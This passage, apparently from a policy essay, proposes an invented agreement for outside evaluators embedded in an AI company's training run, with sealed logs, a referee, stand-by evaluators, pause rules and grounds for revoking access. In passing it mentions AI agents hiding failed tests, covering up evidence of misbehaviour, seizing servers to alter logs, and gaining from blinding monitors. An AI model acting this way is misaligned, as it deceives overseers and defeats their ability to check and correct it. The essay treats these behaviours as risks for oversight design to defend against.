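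These are sensible precautions against access that lasts too long, but none of them stops a company from ending access too early. That gap is understandable in a study of security risks, but early revocation remains a problem. The taskforce also wants shared standards for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access, and those standards could address it.

Such standards would still have to list the tools by name, because people can use the same label to mean different things. Hurel and colleagues use Charnock and colleagues' names for the levels of access but put the raw chain of thought in AL2 instead of AL1.

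### When the evaluator has a security problem

Companies have reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. In one, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal server in March, and a flaw silently disabled the server's login check. An attacker got in, asked an agent for the key to an AI company's models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

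In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to unreleased models. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It had also accidentally exposed a database through its website, and the database mistakenly included some outputs from non-public models. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never found it.

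METR's response in May is a useful precedent because METR acted before it knew whether anyone had stolen anything. A careful evaluator might have to stop work in the middle of an evaluation even if the company trusts it completely. An agreement therefore needs a replacement evaluator ready for emergencies as well as disputes.

Under METR's confidentiality policy, only researchers working on an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. METR also reviews who has access and keeps a log of slips and near misses. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions because, METR explains, even confirming that it doesn't have access to a model can reveal confidential information.

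That last problem affects any rule about publishing revocations. If a company has kept an evaluation secret, announcing its end reveals that the company had an unreleased model. The two sides can avoid this by announcing the agreement when they sign it, without describing the model. A later notice then reveals only that access has changed.

### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) argues that most research on deeper access has focused on companies' security and overlooked evaluators' privacy. It also argues that an evaluator's independence or results are hard to trust without that privacy.

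A secure enclave could in principle let a company have its model tested without showing the evaluator the weights or seeing the test questions. Suppose an evaluator encrypts 500 secret questions and the company encrypts the model. The enclave's chip gives both of them signed proof of which program it is running, and they release their keys to the enclave only if that is the program they agreed on. The program then puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases the score.

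Privacy of this kind would also protect the evaluator from retaliation, because a company can't cut off access just before a damaging result if it can't see what she is testing. But an enclave suits a fixed set of tests better than an open-ended investigation. An embedded evaluator who asks an engineer about a strange change to the rewards reveals what she is interested in. For open-ended investigations, the agreement has to make revoking access less useful to the company.

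### An invented agreement

The agreement below is an invented example, and its numbers are guesses at what might work. It covers a 60-day reinforcement learning run in which AI agents practise software tasks, some of them with internet access.

Its scope draws on two METR proposals. In July, according to The Decoder, METR proposed that outsiders investigating incidents be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would try to trace misbehaviour to the training that encouraged it. METR's October proposal, which also asks for private interviews, timely publication and disclosure of limits on access, has three parts. As METR describes them, the first covers a company's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding worse misalignment, the second covers whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and the third covers how much AI is speeding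 up its research. The invented agreement covers the first two.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Access | Six evaluators may test saved copies of the model, read the agents' transcripts and the monitoring software's alerts, see changes to the rewards, and interview staff in private. They work on company machines and may not copy anything. |
| Expiry | Accounts close on day 90, which leaves 30 days for analysis. Each login token lasts 15 minutes and renews automatically until someone suspends the account. |
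| Changes | The company may propose a safer way to see the same material. The old access continues until the referee agrees that the new one is good enough. |
| Emergency override | Evaluators may open relevant material outside the scope if they suspect imminent serious harm. They must give a reason, and the referee reviews every use. |
| Publication | Evaluators publish without the company's approval. The company has ten working days to request redactions in listed categories. |
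| Notice of revocation | Both sides publish every suspension and revocation within 48 hours, with the type of ground, who is still watching, and whether the evaluator disputes it. |
| Sealed logs | The company sends encrypted transcripts, alerts, reward changes and access records to an outside custodian as the run produces them. |
| Stand-by evaluator | A second organisation, which the referee chose before the run, starts work within 24 hours of a suspension. |
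| Pause | If no outsider can see the run, the agents lose internet access at once. After 24 hours the company saves the model and stops training until somebody can see it again. |

The referee could be a retired judge with a technical adviser. Both sides appoint the referee before the run, and neither side can dismiss the referee on its own. The company pays the whole fee in advance so that it can't withhold payment after an unwelcome decision.

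Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports four conditions that Anthropic sets for good outside evaluation: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. An evaluator that meets all four could still lose its access the next day. The last three clauses in the table are meant to address that risk.

### Who can open the sealed logs

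The custodian holds the encrypted logs but can't read them. The company, the evaluator and the referee each hold one piece of the key, and opening the logs requires any two of the three. The evaluator and the referee can therefore read them without the company's consent, which the IAEA could not do with the recordings in Iran. The company and the referee can open them to investigate a leak.

Sending the logs out immediately also guards against tampering by the AI agents. An agent that gains control of the company's servers on day 30 can't change the logs the custodian received on day 29. METR warned in a post of 6 October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools for observing them as critical to security.

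The custodian can only store what the company sends, though. To check for omissions, evaluators could send the model a few prompts of their own at random times and later confirm that the logs contain them. This would detect a broken recorder or careless filtering, but not a second run that the company kept secret.

### Grounds for ending access

In an emergency, the company has to act before anyone can hold a hearing. The agreement therefore lets the company suspend access, but only the referee can revoke it.

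| When access can end | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Immediately, by suspension | Signs that someone has stolen an evaluator's login, evidence that an evaluator leaked or copied protected material, or a court order |
| After ten working days' notice | A new business tie that threatens the evaluator's independence, the loss of staff with essential skills, or repeated small breaches after a warning |
| Never | An unwelcome finding, public criticism of a redaction, a request for embarrassing records, a conversation that an employee started, or an approaching product launch |

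The company has 24 hours to give the referee its evidence, or the suspension lapses. The referee then has to restore, restrict or revoke access within 72 hours of the suspension. A suspension should cover only the accounts that the evidence concerns, unless the company can't yet tell which ones are safe.

The "never" row is easy to write but harder to enforce, because a company can always look for a more acceptable reason to give. It may be glad to find that an evaluator it dislikes has broken a security rule. The referee can't ignore the breach, but can ask how the company treats its own staff. If an engineer who takes a document home gets a warning, an evaluator who does the same shouldn't lose access to the whole run.

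When a suspension begins, the evaluator's earlier conclusions also need an end date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when important assumptions fail. A company shouldn't be able to remove an evaluator on day 20 and then advertise the favourable report from day 15 as if it covered day 60.

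### What a refusal reveals

A company may keep its evaluators but refuse to show them something. How far the refusal counts against it depends on how often a company with nothing to hide would also refuse:

odds of a problem after refusal = odds before × (chance of refusal if there is a problem ÷ chance of refusal if there isn't)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that some reward records show a serious problem. A company would refuse to hand them over 60% of the time if they showed a problem, and 20% of the time if they didn't, to protect trade secrets. A refusal then raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 25%, which is worrying but far from proof.

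Now suppose the company can show the records to the referee alone, who tells the evaluator only whether they support the company's claim. An innocent company has much less reason to refuse, so its refusal rate might fall to 5%. If a company with a problem still refuses 60% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of a problem to 57%. These invented numbers illustrate why an adverse inference is fairer after the company has turned down a safe way to comply.

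Under the agreement, if a company's refusal is unjustified, the evaluator reports the company's claim as unverified, and the company may not cite the evaluation to support it. The evaluator does not call the claim false, because even at 57% the company could well be innocent.

### A suspected leak on day 20

On the morning of day 20, a security officer at the company finds an anonymous post that describes how the run rewards its agents. Two of the six evaluators have opened a document with similar wording.

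| Time | What happens | Who outside can see the run |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20, 9:10 | The company suspends all six accounts because it suspects a shared office network. The last tokens expire by 9:25. | Nobody after 9:25, but the logs keep recording |
| Day 20, 9:25 | The agents lose internet access. Training continues on tasks that don't need it. | Nobody live |
| Day 20, 17:00 | The company gives the referee the post and the reasons for its suspicion. | Nobody live |
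| Day 21, 8:00 | Two stand-by evaluators start work on the company's premises. They confirm that they can see the monitors, and the agents get internet access back. | The stand-by evaluators |
| Day 22, 9:00 | Both sides announce the suspension. The evaluator disputes it. | The stand-by evaluators |
| Day 23, 9:00 | The referee decides. | Depends on the decision |

Outsiders lose their live view for less than 23 hours, and the logs cover that period. If the contract had simply let the company end access, outsiders would have seen nothing for about 40 days, or two-thirds of the run.

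The referee and the company open the access records. They might find that 40 employees had also read the document, and that the post includes a detail from a later draft that neither evaluator had opened. The referee would then restore access, perhaps on new laptops, and the evaluators could read the logs from the days they missed. If the records instead showed that one evaluator had pasted the passage into a personal account, that person would lose access permanently. Their colleagues might keep access, depending on whether they knew and whether their organisation reported the breach when it found out.

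Suppose, though, that on day 19 the evaluators had told the company they were finding agents that hid failed tests. The leak now looks like an excuse. The referee may never learn whether it was one, but the company gains little from it under the agreement, because the evaluators send encrypted notes to the custodian every evening. The notes have a separate key, and the company holds no part of it. On day 21 the referee lets the stand-by team read the notes, and the team looks for hidden test failures.

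This replacement would still be worse than uninterrupted access. The stand-by evaluators don't know the staff, and might not realise that an odd change to the rewards on day 12 matters. Short visits during the first 20 days would help, at some extra cost.

The agreement would also need enough qualified people for two teams. Hiring them may be harder than funding them. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it still struggles to hire. The standby team could instead come from a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The standby team would need its own computers and accounts, so that an attacker who broke into the first evaluator's systems wouldn't automatically get into the second's.

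### Why would a company sign this?

Embedded evaluation is voluntary, so many companies might refuse the hypothetical agreement. Signing it would mean giving up some control over their evaluators just when they might want it most.

Buyers could give AI companies a reason to sign. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of buying advanced AI, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. A company could also begin with the less demanding clauses. Agreeing to publish every revocation would require almost nothing of a company unless it revoked access. Companies could then no longer withdraw without public notice, as METR let them do in its spring trial.

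A company's refusal to sign is weak evidence against it while nearly all its competitors also refuse, but becomes stronger evidence once several have signed and found the terms tolerable. Some company may still tolerate suspicion indefinitely, and only a law can compel such a company to cooperate. An article in Fortune (2026) argues for one such law, the FRONTIER Act, an American bill under which experts outside the AI companies would judge whether the companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The article predicts that independent verification will become its own field, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. A law could also set minimum terms for revocation, so that a company couldn't get a better deal by threatening to withdraw.

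### The price of a pause

Pausing a large training run is expensive. If a 60-day run uses 20,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, the run costs $86.4 million, and each idle day adds $1.44 million. A 5% chance of a two-day pause therefore adds an expected $144,000, or about 0.17% of the run's cost. The company could probably afford that, but the delay may worry it more than the idle chips if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

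A hacker who cuts the evaluators' connection could also force a pause, as could an evaluator who logs off to put pressure on the company. To stop training under the invented agreement, either would have to keep two separate organisations from seeing the run for 24 hours. A hacker could still cut off the agents' internet access much sooner. That would be a nuisance, but it seems a reasonable trade-off because agents with internet access can do damage within minutes.

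The pause partly makes up for its drawbacks by leaving little to gain from blinding the monitor. If the run continued, a company with something to hide would benefit from blinding the monitor, and a misbehaving AI agent might too. Because the run stops, the company will be in a hurry to get an evaluator back, perhaps before anyone has finished checking for a leak, so the referee rather than the company decides when suspended evaluators return.

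The 24 hours would be wrong for some activities. A run in which agents have no tools and no outside connection might safely continue for a week on recordings alone. A company testing whether agents can break into computers should probably stop as soon as the live view fails.

### A new target for thieves

Sealed logs would be worth stealing, because sixty days of transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, would let a competitor train its own model to imitate the company's. Hurel and colleagues count such copying as a form of model theft. They also note that in 2023, after Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network.

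The weights should therefore never go into the logs. Splitting the key protects the rest fairly well, because a thief would need the encrypted copy and two of the three pieces. If the chance of stealing each piece is 2% and the thefts are unrelated, the chance of getting at least two is about 0.12%. But a foreign intelligence service might go after all three holders at once, and then the thefts would be related.

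The company could keep the logs on its own servers and send the custodian only a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change. The custodian would then have no copy to steal, but a fingerprint can't replace a file that the company refuses to hand over. As a compromise, the company could send the custodian the alerts, the reward changes, the access records and a random 1% of the transcripts, plus fingerprints of everything else. The custodian would delete its copy a year after the run unless the referee objected. A thief would get far less, but an evaluator investigating a rare kind of misbehaviour might need transcripts that the custodian doesn't have.
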